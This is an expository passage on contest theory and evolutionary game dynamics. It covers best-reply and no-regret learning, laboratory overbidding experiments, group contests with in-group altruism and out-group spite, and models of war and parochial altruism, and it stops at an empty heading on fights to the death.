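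Even identical players can overshoot if they all adjust at once. Suppose five applicants each prepare for 15 hours, then repeatedly switch to their best replies at the same time. Their effort goes to 17.5 hours, then 13.7, 19.2 and 10.9, moving further from the Nash effort of 16 each time. Small swings die out if each applicant closes less than 80% of the gap to their best reply in each round. *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg, 2024) shows that, in general, the share of the gap that players can safely close must shrink at least in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of players.

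If players adjust continuously, they converge even when they are unequal. Elkind and colleagues prove this by tracking total regret, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best reply. Total regret falls at least as fast as e^(−t), where one unit of time is how long a player would need to reach its best reply at its current speed. For example, two applicants at 50 hours each have a total regret of 17.2 hours, and less than 0.12 hours is left after five units of time. Players who reply to the average of everyone's past efforts also converge if everyone must make at least some small effort, because each new round changes the average less than the one before.

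If one applicant copies whoever earns more and the other calculates his best reply, the one who calculates earns less. Suppose the imitator experiments with 40 hours. Her rival's best reply is 23 hours, which earns him 13.5, while she earns 23.2. She earns more than he does at any effort between 25 and 100 hours, so she has no reason to copy his lower effort.

### Bids that never settle

In an all-pay auction, bids rise and collapse in cycles when two applicants take turns making their best reply to each other. If one applicant bids 1 hour, the other bids 2, and they keep outbidding each other until the job is no longer worth the next hour. One then gives up, the other cuts back to 1 hour, and the bids start rising again. Over a full cycle, each applicant's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 100 hours, as in the Nash equilibrium, and both break even on average.

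When two people compete for a job worth 100 hours to each of them, and each copies whoever did better, they keep raising their hours past 100. If both are spending 150 hours and one tries 151, she gets the job and has a net loss of 51 hours, while the other loses 150 and so copies her. This escalation ends only when one of them happens to cut their hours by more than 100 and ends up better off than the winner, who spent more than the job was worth.

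Over many rounds, a no-regret learner earns about as much as it would have earned by making the best single bid every time. Some algorithms achieve this using only their own payoffs. In a two-player contest, such learners spend the Nash amount on average. This is because the contest can be turned into a game with a fixed total by adding the rival's effort to each player's payoff. The two payoffs then always sum to V, and nobody's incentives change, because no player controls what its rival spends. In a game with a fixed total, the average behaviour of two no-regret learners must approach an equilibrium. Elkind and colleagues trace the link between contests and such games to Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial.

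Two applicants who learn without regret therefore prepare for an average of 25 hours each in a Tullock contest with r = 1, and 50 hours each in an all-pay auction. Their bids may never settle, however. In the race between best replies, the bids keep changing even though neither bidder could have done noticeably better with a fixed bid. Simple reinforcement learners, which repeat whatever has worked, also respond only to their own payoffs, but the guarantee doesn't cover all of them because some don't avoid regret. The guarantee also fails with three or more players. Elkind and colleagues mention research on both convergence and chaotic behaviour in all-pay auctions. They describe learning in Tullock contests as unexplored when players know only their own effort and whether they won, as is the case for most job applicants.

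### Cycles in waiting times

If two birds contest a territory and copy whichever did better, their waiting times only go up, because the bird that leaves first always does worse. In a large population, the time contests take can limit how long birds wait, even if displaying itself does them no harm, because a bird stuck in one contest misses others.

*War of attrition with implicit time cost*, by Eriksson, Lindgren and Lundh, models a population in which patient players win more often but take part in fewer contests, because their contests last longer. The winner of each contest gets 1 and the loser gets a smaller prize, k. Each strategy's share of the population then grows or shrinks according to how far its earnings are above or below average, a process known as replicator dynamics.

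If k is below about 0.17, waiting times cycle indefinitely. A likely reason is that when most birds leave early, slightly more patient ones win nearly everything, so waiting times lengthen. Eventually the patient birds spend so long deadlocked with each other that impatient ones do better by collecting many small prizes in the same time. Above 0.17, the simulated populations converged to a stable mixture of waiting times from every starting point Eriksson and colleagues tried. That mixture can still be wasteful. At k = 0.3, 54% of the birds are in a contest at any moment, and the average bird earns about a fifth of what it would if every contest ended immediately.

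For k between 0.17 and about 0.52, the mixture fails the ESS test because some groups of newcomers would at first do better than the residents. The population still returns to the mixture after a small disturbance, so failing the test doesn't always mean that selection moves a population away for good.

An explicit cost of displaying makes cycles less likely. If each minute costs c and birds wait an average of g minutes between contests, the population behaves as if displaying were free and the loser's prize were

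(k + cg)/(1 + cg)

When g is fixed, the threshold for convergence is 0.12 instead of 0.17. So even if losers get nothing, waiting times converge as long as displaying for the length of an average gap would reduce a player's payoff by more than about 14% of the winner's prize.

*Evolutionary Games on Infinite Strategy Sets* (Anderson, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that a war of attrition with a continuous range of waiting times can fail to converge to a Nash equilibrium, although versions with a finite list of waiting times do converge. The paper's theory assumes that a player's payoff changes smoothly with its waiting time. In the standard game the payoff can jump, because a player that waits slightly longer than a common waiting time beats every rival that uses it. Anderson and colleagues constructed a variant with continuous payoffs and proved that it is stable. A simulation that rounds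 waiting times to the nearest minute could therefore converge even if the game it is meant to represent would not.

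## What people spend when they can see rivals' payoffs

In theory, people who copy the highest earner waste more than people who work out their best reply. Economists have tested this in the laboratory, where they can measure effort exactly. In a typical experiment, students receive points and decide how many to spend on tickets for a prize. The computer draws a winning ticket, everyone keeps the points they did not spend, and a new round begins. At the end, students exchange their points for money. Each round is a Tullock contest with r = 1.

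### How far spending exceeds the Nash level

Millner and Pratt ran the first such experiment in 1989. Pairs of subjects competed for $8, so the Nash effort was $2 each, and on average they spent significantly more. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 experiments and reported significant overspending in 28 of them. The median excess over Nash was 72%, and the excess ranged from 10% to 256% across the 28 studies. Sylwestrzak (2025), in *Overbidding in contests*, still describes overspending as widespread.

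Experimenters call this overbidding, which is a weaker claim than overdissipation. At the median rate, two players would together spend 86% of the prize, and four would spend 129%. Subjects in several of the experiments lost money on average, although they could have kept all their points by spending nothing.

Overbidding varies between studies partly because their designs differ. Sheremeta found that it rises with the number of players and with the endowment (the points a subject can spend) relative to the prize. A regression on these two features, and on whether subjects kept the same rivals throughout, accounts for 45% of the variation. It predicts overbidding of only 22% for two players with an endowment equal to the prize and a new rival each round.

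### Does the excess match the evolutionarily stable strategy?

Selection on relative payoff also pushes spending above the Nash level, which matches the direction of the observed effect, but the theory predicts its size too. If players learn only from the others in their own contest, they should spend n/(n−1) times the Nash effort, so the excess should shrink from 100% with two players to 12.5% with nine.

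Lim, Matros and Turocy ran the same contest with two, four and nine players. The prize was 1,000 points and each subject could spend up to 1,200. Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton (2013), in *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games*, list the results as percentages of Nash spending, which imply the following efforts:

| Players | Nash effort, each | Stable effort, each | Actual effort, each | Actual total |
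|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 325 | 650 |
| 4 | 188 | 250 | 302 | 1,208 |
| 9 | 99 | 111 | 326 | 2,934 |

Subjects each spent about the same whether they had one rival or eight. Those in pairs spent less than the stable effort, while those in groups of nine spent far more, with a group's combined spending almost three times the value of the prize.

The table's comparison is also the most favorable one for the ESS, because Lim and colleagues reshuffled the groups every round. If subjects learned from all of the fifty or so people in their treatment, the evolutionarily stable effort would be only about 2% above the Nash level.

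Comparing fixed pairs with changing pairs is another test. Fixed pairs who see nobody else's results should spend twice the Nash amount, while twelve people who keep changing partners should spend at most 9% more than Nash. Fallucchi and colleagues list two experiments with the same prize, endowment and number of rounds, one with fixed pairs and one with changing pairs. The fixed pairs spent 126% of the Nash amount and the changing pairs 131%.

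This comparison is weak on its own, since only 16 subjects played in the fixed pairs. Fixed pairs in another experiment spent 205%, close to the predicted amount, but changing pairs have spent from 110% to 216%. Sheremeta ran a regression and found no significant effect of keeping groups together. Rivals who meet repeatedly may also learn to hold back, which would hide some of the extra spending expected under selection.

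Results from other contests fit no better. Davis and Reilly found overbidding in all-pay auctions with more than two bidders, but Potters and colleagues did not find it with two, where a closed pair should spend twice the prize. In a 2010 experiment, *Less fighting than expected*, Hannah Hörisch and Oliver Kirchkamp found that subjects overbid in all-pay auctions but gave up sooner than Nash equilibrium predicts in wars of attrition, where overspending should be greatest.

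### Showing subjects what their rivals earned

If subjects overspend because they copy the highest earner, their spending should depend on what they know about their rivals. None of those comparisons changes what they know, but Fallucchi and colleagues varied it. They put 123 students at the University of Nottingham into groups of three, which stayed together for 60 rounds. In each round, every subject received 1,000 points and competed for a prize of 1,000. No information passed between groups, so each group was a population of three. Total spending in such a group is 667 points at the Nash equilibrium and 1,000 under the evolutionarily stable strategy.

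Some groups played a lottery. In the others, each subject received a share of the prize equal to their share of the spending, which keeps expected payoffs the same as in the lottery but removes the luck. In half the groups of each kind, subjects saw only their own results, and in the other half they also saw what each rival had spent and earned.

| Prize | Results shown | Total, rounds 1–30 | Total, rounds 31–60 | Contests with a total above the prize, rounds 31–60 |
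|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Own | 842 | 657 | 6% |
| Shared | Everyone's | 884 | 794 | 23% |
| Lottery | Own | 1,152 | 1,110 | 59% |
| Lottery | Everyone's | 916 | 752 | 26% |

When the prize was shared, subjects who saw only their own results spent almost exactly the Nash total. Those who also saw their rivals' results spent about 20% more than the Nash total, which is 38% of the way from there to the stable total. In Ireland's terms, they behaved as if they gave their rivals' average payoff a weight of 0.38.

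In the lottery, showing subjects what others spent and earned had the opposite effect, reducing spending to 13% above the Nash level. Subjects who learned only whether they had won spent more in total than the prize was worth, and 60 rounds of experience barely changed this. In the second half, 70% of them earned less than if they had never bought a ticket. Their total spending was also above the evolutionarily stable level, but copying the highest earner can't explain this, because they never saw what anyone else spent or earned.

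Fallucchi and colleagues compared each subject's change in spending with the change each rule required, to find out which rules subjects followed. The figures below are for rounds 31–60, when subjects saw everyone's results. A figure of 0.50 means subjects closed about half the gap between their last spending and the amount the rule required, holding the other rules constant.

| Rule | Shared prize | Lottery |
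|---|---|---|
| Best reply to rivals' last efforts | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Copy the rivals' average effort | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Copy the highest earner | 0.10 | 0.13 |

So people copy success, but the best reply influences them about five times as strongly. That would explain why spending with a shared prize rose above the Nash level but stopped well short of the stable total. Imitation also seems to account for only part of the rise. When Fallucchi and colleagues included it in their estimates for the shared prize, the unexplained upward push fell from 58 points per round to 44.

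In the lottery, the highest earner is the winner, so by copying the highest earner, subjects copied luck as well as good choices. Fallucchi and colleagues checked whether subjects instead copied the effort with the highest expected payoff, which is the comparison in Schaffer's test, and found no sign that they did. Copying winners should make spending drift above even the stable total, but subjects could also see everyone's efforts and tell that they were spending too much.

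In a follow-up lottery, subjects could buy tickets publicly or privately, at the same price and with the same chance of winning. By the second half, total spending had settled at about 1,196 points and 88% of it was private, so subjects were withholding most of the information that had lowered spending.

### Showing subjects who their rivals are

*Facing Your Opponents* (Mago, Samak and Sheremeta, 2016) varied whether groups saw photographs of their members and whether they received information about the others' efforts. Groups of four stayed together for 20 rounds and competed for 80 points, and each member had an endowment of 80. The Nash effort is 15 points, and the stable effort within a closed group is 20.

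According to Fallucchi and colleagues, subjects in the condition without photographs spent about 29 points each when they saw only their own results and 28 when they had full feedback. They suspect that 20 rounds were too few for a clear difference to emerge. In the first 20 rounds of their own lottery, the difference was not significant either.

Feedback did make subjects more alike in how much they spent. Fallucchi and colleagues found this too: in their lottery, the average gap between the highest and lowest spender in a group was 628 points without feedback and 403 with it. People otherwise differ widely in how much they spend. Sheremeta cites an experiment in which women spent 25% more than men. Both the Nash equilibrium and the ESS predict the same effort from everyone in such a contest.

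Photographs of rivals reduced spending. This is some of the better evidence that feelings about rivals matter, because a photograph does not change the odds or make the best reply easier to find. An earlier version of the paper, *Facing Your Opponents* (2013), attributes the result to a smaller "social distance" between the players. Its model assumes that players want to earn more than others and also enjoy winning itself. Sheremeta reports that 67% of the subjects behaved as if they sought a higher relative payoff.

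Concern for relative payoff cannot explain all the spending in this experiment, however. If the subjects without a photograph had cared only about beating the average of the other three, they would have spent 20 points each, but they spent 28 or 29. To explain the difference, the pleasure of winning would have to be worth at least another 44 points to them, more than half of the prize.

### Spite or a joy of winning?

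Herrmann and Orzen looked for spite in a two-player contest where the prize and the endowment were each 16 points. Their 46 subjects spent about 8.6 points each, more than twice the Nash effort of 4. According to Fallucchi and colleagues, Herrmann and Orzen showed that a dislike of inequality could in theory cause such overspending, but the subjects' choices did not fit that explanation. The subjects acted as if they enjoyed earning more than their opponent, and Herrmann and Orzen suggested that the reason might be a joy of winning.

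Average spending alone cannot show whether subjects care about relative payoff. Two players who care only about relative payoff would spend 8 points each in this contest, but subjects who picked a number between 0 and 16 at random would also average 8. These two averages are equal in every two-player contest where the endowment equals the prize.

Balafoutas and colleagues measured people's attitudes to others' payoffs in a separate task and found that spiteful and inequality-averse subjects worked harder in contests. But few people seem to care only about relative payoff. Sheremeta describes experiments in which pairs who could talk usually cut their spending to almost nothing, and others in which subjects often settled the contest with a coin flip, even when the result did not bind them. Two players who cared only about relative payoff would gain nothing by agreeing to spend less, because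 their relative payoffs always sum to zero.

To measure the joy of winning, Sheremeta had groups of four compete for 120 points for 30 rounds, and then for a prize of zero. More than 40% of subjects still spent points when the prize was zero. Those who spent more in that contest also tended to spend more in the earlier rounds, though the correlation was only 0.31. Average effort in the earlier rounds was about 52% above the Nash equilibrium. For the joy of winning to explain this, winning would have to be worth about 62 points on top of the prize.

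Some of the spending on the empty prize may have had other causes. Subjects may have felt that the experimenter expected them to bid, and people who misjudge one contest may misjudge the other. A joy of winning worth a fixed amount also doesn't explain the group-size results, because it would raise spending by the same percentage for any number of players. To fit Lim and colleagues' results, the joy would have to be worth 300 points in a pair and about 2,300 in a group of nine. Beating eight people may be more enjoyable than beating one, but a nearly eightfold difference seems large.

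### Mistakes, small stakes and overconfidence

Mistakes explain the group-size results better. In a model called quantal response equilibrium, players choose better efforts more often than worse ones but sometimes err, and they expect rivals to do the same. The more mistakes they make, the closer their average effort comes to the midpoint of the allowed range. With an endowment of 1,200 points the midpoint is 600, which is above the Nash effort, so mistakes raise average spending. The increase is largest in large groups, where the Nash effort is lowest.

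The model also predicts that a small endowment can turn overspending into underspending. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four, a prize of 120 and a Nash effort of 22.5:

| Most a subject could spend | Random choice, on average | Actual effort |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 29.3 |
| 40 | 20 | 21.0 |

Both limits are above the Nash effort and the stable effort of 30 for a closed group, so neither theory predicts a change. A joy of winning worth 62 points doesn't predict one either. Only 12 subjects played under the lower limit, and Sheremeta cautions that a smaller endowment also leaves subjects with less money. But an experiment by Shupp had a similar result. His groups of four could spend up to 40 points each, the Nash effort was 27, and subjects spent 18 or 19 whether or not they saw their rivals' results.

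The shape of the endowment effect is less certain. Sheremeta assumed in his regression that overbidding rises linearly with the endowment. A later reanalysis of the same data, *Overbidding And Heterogeneous Behavior In Contest Experiments: A Comment On The Endowment Effect*, also finds support for an inverted U, in which overbidding rises at first and then falls when endowments are very large.

Mistakes may persist partly because they cost so little. In Fallucchi and colleagues' experiment, the prize was worth 15 pence. If both rivals spent the Nash effort, a subject who spent twice as much lost about 56 points per round, or less than a penny. Over 60 rounds this adds up to about 50 pence, compared with average earnings of £9.40.

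Small stakes cannot be the whole explanation, though, because subjects with shared prizes played for the same money and reached the Nash total. They got more information from each round than lottery players did, since they could tell from their own share how much their rivals had spent, while lottery players learned only whether they had won. When Chowdhury and colleagues made overspending more expensive by having the cost of effort rise faster than effort itself, spending came close to Nash with shared prizes but stayed above it in the lottery.

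Overconfidence explains less of the results. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris find that it lowers effort in contests between two equally able players, yet pairs in the laboratory regularly overspend. Misjudged odds don't explain this overspending either. People tend to overrate small chances and underrate large ones, and Sheremeta calculates that this would cut the effort of two players from 25% of the prize to 13%, while slightly raising the effort of fifteen. Aversion to risk and to losses also lowers spending, so the other explanations have to account for even more overspending.

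### Treatments that would separate the explanations

The explanations predict different changes in overbidding, measured as the percentage by which spending exceeds Nash:

| Explanation | More players in a closed group | Shared prize instead of a lottery | Results from other groups | Higher value of points in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on relative payoff | Falls | No change | Falls | No change |
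| Joy of winning, worth a fixed sum of money | No change | Disappears | No change | Falls |
| Mistakes | Rises | Falls if the feedback is clearer | Falls if the results help subjects learn | Falls |

The group-size results favour mistakes as the explanation for overspending. Sharing the prize removed the excess for subjects who saw only their own results but not for those who saw everyone's, which points to more than one cause. If subjects overspent because they enjoyed winning, the lottery groups with full feedback should have spent more than the groups who shared the prize, but in the last 30 rounds they did not. Masiliunas and colleagues found that subjects overbid less against computers whose moves they knew in advance. This separates the explanations less well, because such opponents remove both the target for spite and the need to guess what a rival will do.

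The third column contains the most direct test of selection on relative payoff, and Fallucchi and colleagues' design could easily be extended to run it. If groups of three saw the results of three other groups as well as their own, the comparison group would grow from three to twelve, and the stable total would fall from 1,000 points to 727. The test would work best with a shared prize, because subjects competing for one already reach Nash without seeing anyone else's results, so mistakes would be less likely to confuse the comparison. If spending rose when subjects saw their own rivals' results and fell again when they also saw the other groups' results, neither a joy of winning nor a fixed dislike of rivals would explain the pattern.

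## Contests between groups

When a group competes for a prize, each member's effort is a burden only to her but benefits everyone on her side. Suppose two neighbours on each of two streets are campaigning for a bus stop on their own street. The council will build only one, and it would be worth 100 hours of work to each person on the winning street. A street's chance of getting it equals its share of all the hours spent campaigning, so this is a Tullock contest with r = 1 between the two streets' total hours.

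If all four care only about their own payoffs, each campaigns for 12.5 hours. At that point, one more hour raises a street's chance by about one percentage point. That gain is worth an hour to the woman who campaigns and another hour to her neighbour, who did nothing for it. She stops there because her own gain only just makes up for the hour she puts in, and she ignores his. If the neighbours on each street maximised their joint payoff instead of free-riding, all four would campaign for 25 hours.

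Free-riding limits spending in a wasteful contest. Each of the four expects to gain 37.5 if they all spend 12.5 hours, but only 25 if they all spend 25 hours. Hu and Treich (2018), in *Intergroup Conflict with Intragroup Altruism*, likewise find that more altruism within a group raises total effort. They also find that larger groups are more likely to win if their members are altruistic enough, whereas the economist Mancur Olson had argued that free-riding puts large groups at a disadvantage.

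The woman's extra hour also makes each of the two people on the other street lose an hour. When selection acts on relative payoff, their losses help her, but the benefit to her neighbour hurts her.

### Two rivals and one teammate

Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict*, work out which effect is larger. Two groups of m members compete, and everyone in the winning group receives V. Selection compares each player with all 2m − 1 others, teammates included. If p is the chance that a mutant's group wins and x is the mutant's effort, the relative payoff is

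pV − x − [(m−1)pV + m(1−p)V]/(2m−1) + a constant

which simplifies to

p × 2mV/(2m−1) − x + a constant.

A player always has one more rival than she has teammates, so the harm outweighs the help by one person's winnings. Since the whole population is N = 2m players, selection again acts as if the prize were NV/(N−1), exactly as in a contest between individuals. The stable effort is V/(2(2m−1)) each, compared with V/(4m) for selfish players. For a prize worth 100 hours to each winner:

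| Members per group | Selfish effort, each | Stable effort, each | Selfish total | Stable total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 50 | 66.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.6 | 50 | 55.6 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 50 | 51.3 |

The totals look large only when compared with one person's winnings. A bus stop that two people use is worth 200 hours to their street, so 66.7 hours of campaigning is a third of its value. In general, the stable total is 1/(2m−1) of the prize's value to the whole winning group, so overdissipation never occurs in this model.

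The share is the same if the prize is money that the winners split equally. Four people who compete separately for 100 hours' worth of money spend all 100 under selection, but they spend 33.3 if they compete as two pairs and the winning pair splits the money. Cheikbossian (2021), in *Evolutionarily stable in-group altruism in intergroup conflict over (local) public goods*, points out that if the winners instead divide the prize in proportion to effort, nobody can free-ride and the contest is again one between individuals.

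The outcome also depends on whose results people look at, as it did for the job applicants. Konrad and Morath do not consider this, but their formula can be adapted to show it. Neighbours on a street share the same bus stop, so if they copied only each other, whoever campaigned less would always be ahead, and effort would fall to zero. If they looked only at the other street, each would campaign for 25 hours. If they learned from a whole city of similar campaigns, each would again campaign for about 12.5 hours.

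### Is out-group spite needed?

Konrad and Morath then let preferences evolve instead of effort. A player puts a weight of a on each teammate's payoff and −s on each rival's, and nobody can see anyone else's weights. The preferences are stable if they lead to the stable effort, which requires

a(m−1) + sm = 1/(2m−1)

For the two streets this is a + 2s = 1/3. Neighbours campaign for 16.7 hours if they put a weight of 1/3 on each other's payoff and are indifferent to the other street. They campaign for the same time if they are indifferent to each other and put a weight of −1/6 on each rival's payoff, or if they combine half of each weight. In groups of five the weights are much smaller, about 0.03 for pure altruism and 0.02 for pure spite.

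As far as effort in the contest goes, in-group altruism alone is therefore enough, and the model gives no reason to expect hostility to outsiders. Konrad and Morath's theorem includes the case with no spite, and they describe altruism and spite as substitutes. The model doesn't require altruism either. Someone who puts a weight of −1/3 on everyone, including her neighbour, also campaigns for 16.7 hours. Konrad and Morath exclude her only because they assume that a is not negative.

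The attitudes lead to different behaviour once people can do something other than campaign. The following calculation is not in the paper. If a player spends an hour on a favour for her teammate, she loses an hour and the average of the other three rises, so she falls behind however useful the favour is. If she spends an hour harming one rival, she gets ahead whenever the rival loses more than three hours. Selection on relative payoff would therefore eliminate anyone whose altruism extended to such favours, so in-group altruism looks fragile in this theory. The preference that does well both in campaigning and in these other activities is a weight of −1/3 on everyone else's payoff.

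People do not seem to care only about their payoff relative to the whole population. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) describes an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which subjects gave more to members of their own language group. They also punished people who had treated a member of that group ungenerously, and did so more severely when the offender was an outsider. Concern for relative payoff across the whole population can explain the punishment of outsiders but not the gifts.

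A model by Eaton and colleagues separates altruism towards teammates from spite towards the other group by giving players one kind of effort for seizing a resource and another for turning it into goods. According to Cheikbossian, their simulations produced both attitudes. But players in the model can see each other's preferences, which introduces a different mechanism.

### When teammates can see each other's altruism

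Cheikbossian studies that mechanism in a simpler contest. Players from a very large population meet at random in pairs, and k pairs compete for a prize that both members of the winning pair enjoy. Each player weights her teammate's payoff by a and sees everyone else's weight. In a population this large, a preference spreads only if it raises its owner's own payoff, which it does here by changing how hard the others work.

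Suppose everyone is selfish and one mutant is slightly altruistic. She works harder. If there are more than two pairs, the rival pairs respond by cutting back a little, which helps her. Her teammate may cut back too, which hurts her, or may work harder. His response depends on how the two efforts combine:

pair's effort = (e₁^γ + e₂^γ)^(1/γ)

At γ = 1, the teammates' hours add up, and whichever teammate cares more does all the work. The lower γ is, the more each teammate's work depends on the other's. At γ = −1, a pair achieves nothing if either member does nothing, as when one neighbour writes the petition and the other delivers it.

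Cheikbossian finds that the stable weight is

a = [(k² − 2)(1 − γ) − k] / [(k² + 2)(1 − γ) − k(1 − 2γ)]

For a prize worth 100 hours to each winner, this gives:

| Pairs competing | Selfish effort, each | Stable a at γ = ½ | Effort, each | Stable a at γ = −1 | Effort, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | −0.33 | 8.3 | 0.33 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 0.09 | 12.1 | 0.85 | 20.5 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 0.48 | 11.9 | 1.05 | 16.4 |

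With two pairs and γ = ½, teammates evolve to be spiteful towards each other. A member who is known to be spiteful works less, and her teammate makes up part of the difference. The effort she saves is worth more to her than the fall in the pair's chance of winning. The contest is then less wasteful than one between selfish players. With more rival pairs, or when the work depends more on both members, teammates evolve to be altruistic instead, and effort rises above the selfish level.

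The results hold only against mutants whose preferences are close to the common one. If γ is too near 1, no stable weight exists, because selection keeps favouring more spite within the pair. Konrad and Morath also assume that hours add up, yet they find that players work harder than selfish players would. This happens because their population is small, which makes harming rivals advantageous, and because preferences are hidden, which prevents a teammate from exploiting a player's generosity.

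The prize may also grow or shrink with the effort spent on it. *The evolutionary stability of in-group altruism in productive and destructive group contests* compares wars, which destroy part of the prize, with contests such as patent races, where effort adds to its value. In-group altruism is always stronger in destructive contests. Strongly productive contests lead to spite within groups, though this is less likely when the groups are small and numerous.

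### What groups do in experiments

When two groups compete and each member of the winning group receives V, selfish members of each group should spend V/4 in total whatever the group's size, so individual effort should fall in inverse proportion to group size. Cheikbossian reports that experiments by Abbink and colleagues in 2010, and by several later teams, generally found that subjects contributed more than the selfish prediction.

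Selection on relative payoff also predicts overspending, but not much. In a closed population of two groups of m members, the excess over Nash should be 1/(2m−1), which is 33% for pairs and 14% for groups of four. In *Productive and Destructive Group Contests*, Cheikbossian and Rosaz (2025) ran contests in which effort lowered, raised or did not change the value of the prize. They report overinvestment and no negative effect of group size, whether or not effort changed the prize's value. If members of large groups spend as much as members of small ones, the excess over Nash must grow with group size, but the theory predicts it should shrink.

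The same mismatch appeared when individuals competed in groups of two, four and nine, and mistakes could again explain it. Loyalty to the group would also raise spending. An experiment could distinguish loyalty from mistakes by giving subjects a second task in which they can help a teammate without affecting the contest, and checking whether those who help also spend more in the contest.

### Rejecting a peaceful division

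Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, treat each state as a single player, so there is no free-riding. They ask when two states will fight over a prize they could share. N states meet in pairs, and each pair faces a proposed division that it can only accept or reject. If the two states fight, they enter a Tullock contest in which their strengths, b and 1 − b, multiply their efforts. In equilibrium both exert the same effort, so b is also the first state's chance of winning.

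A state that maximises its own payoff accepts any share of at least

b²

because that is what it expects to gain from fighting. Under selection on relative payoff, it accepts only shares of at least

b(1 + (N−2)b)/(N−1)

which is always more.

Suppose two equally strong states make up the whole population and have a prize of 100 to divide. Payoff-maximisers accept any division that gives each of them at least 25. States whose behaviour has been shaped by selection accept only an equal split. A state that accepted 40 would end up 20 behind its rival. If it fights, it gives up that 40 to stop its rival from getting 60. Both then spend 50 for an even chance of 100, so both expect to gain nothing and neither is behind.

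The effect is weaker but still present in a population of four. Suppose one state is twice as strong as the other (b = 2/3):

| | Least the stronger state accepts | Least the weaker state accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising own payoff | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| Under selection | 51.9 | 18.5 |

Payoff-maximisers would accept an equal split here, but under selection the stronger state rejects it and goes to war. War lowers its expected payoff from 50 to 37 and its rival's from 50 to 3.7. The rival's loss lowers the average payoff of the other three states by 15.4, which is more than the 13 the stronger state loses, so the stronger state gains 2.4 relative to that average.

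The two conditions imply that selection shrinks the range of acceptable divisions to (N−2)/(N−1) of its former width, where N is the number of states. With two states, only the division that exactly matches their strengths remains acceptable. With four states, two thirds of the range remains, and with ten, eight ninths.

Both sides would accept a division in proportion to their strength, however unequal they are. Konrad and Morath conclude that an imbalance of power need not make war more likely if the terms on offer reflect it. Even under selection, wars therefore occur in the model only where states cannot adjust the terms, for instance because the prize comes in two indivisible pieces.

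It is also uncertain whether selection acts on states. Konrad and Morath suggest that it works through imitation rather than through states dying out, with governments copying the decision rules of governments that did better. They also suggest that wars have often involved only a few neighbours, as in Italy in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. But the result holds only if governments copy a state that came out ahead of its neighbours even when its policy left it poorer. A government that instead compared its position with the one it held before the war would reject such a policy.

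### When the winners replace the losers

In all these models, selection depends on individual payoffs and groups do not persist. Konrad and Morath note that their result on favouritism would be the same if everyone changed groups at random after each contest. In other models, whole groups can die out and the winners' descendants replace them, so a trait can spread even though its bearers do worse than their groupmates.

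Choi and Bowles simulated 20 groups of 26 people, in which two genes determine behaviour. One makes people altruistic, so they give up resources to benefit their whole group. The other makes them parochial, meaning hostile to outsiders. Only people with both genes, the parochial altruists, fight. Each trait on its own is a disadvantage, since altruists give up resources for others and parochial people miss out on the gains from peaceful contact with other groups.

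In Choi and Bowles's simulation, described in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), each group meets another in every generation. The fewer tolerant members the groups have, the more likely the meeting is to turn hostile. A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters.

If 80% of one group are fighters and 50% of the other are, for example, the chance of war is 30%. The stronger group wins 65% of such wars and the rest are draws. Whether the war is won or drawn, each fighter on both sides has a 14% chance of dying. If the weaker group loses, three quarters of its survivors also die, and the winners' children fill the empty places. After the groups have met and reproduced, 25% of each group moves to another group at random.

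The simulated populations spent most of their time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings were hostile. In the warlike state, two thirds were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings were hostile. A population could switch from peaceful to warlike in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. War killed 3.6% of the warlike population in each generation, less than a third of the rate Bowles had estimated from archaeological and ethnographic evidence, so the mechanism doesn't depend on implausibly high death rates.

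Parochial altruists persist in the simulation because evenly matched groups avoid war, so groups with many fighters mostly fight, and replace, groups with few. This requires groups to differ from each other. When Choi and Bowles raised the migration rate or the size of the groups, the differences shrank and both war and parochial altruism became rarer. Konrad and Morath's explanation, by contrast, also holds under complete mixing.

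Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman published a related model in 2008. Khan (2008), in *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery*, reprints their definitions, in which belligerence makes a man's group more likely to try to conquer another and bravery makes it more likely to succeed. Lehmann and Feldman's analytical model includes two sexes and treats migration and group size as variables, whereas Choi and Bowles fixed the benchmark migration rate at 25%. Groups in Lehmann and Feldman's model fight over resources that help the winners reproduce, including territory and mates.

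According to *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare*, Lehmann and Feldman showed that kin selection can favour men who risk their lives for the group, even in large groups with low average relatedness. Choi and Bowles say that assortment between close relatives plays no part in their simulation's result, partly because their groups are large. If Lehmann and Feldman are right, though, group size alone doesn't rule out kin selection. Winners who fill a defeated group's territory with their own children will also leave many relatives living together.

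Killing the losers may not be necessary either. *The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery* (Lehmann, 2011) analyses a second route, in which the victors take resources from the defeated group and can support more people for a while.

None of these models shows that humans have inherited a tendency to make war. Choi and Bowles stress that nobody has found the genes they assume, and that a model of present-day behaviour would have to include learning, since teaching can redirect or override hostility to outsiders. In *Tribal war drove human evolution of aggression* (2008), a news report on Lehmann's work with Feldman, Lehmann says that their study does not help to explain wars between states, for which economists and political scientists have their own theories.

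## When contestants fight to the death

The parochial altruists in Choi and Bowles's simulation risk death in wars that benefit their whole group, but some animals fight to the death purely for themselves. Selection on an individual's own payoff is enough to favor such fighting if the animal has little future reproduction to lose, even in a very large population where a rival's loss brings it no benefit in itself.

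### Why most fights stop short of injury

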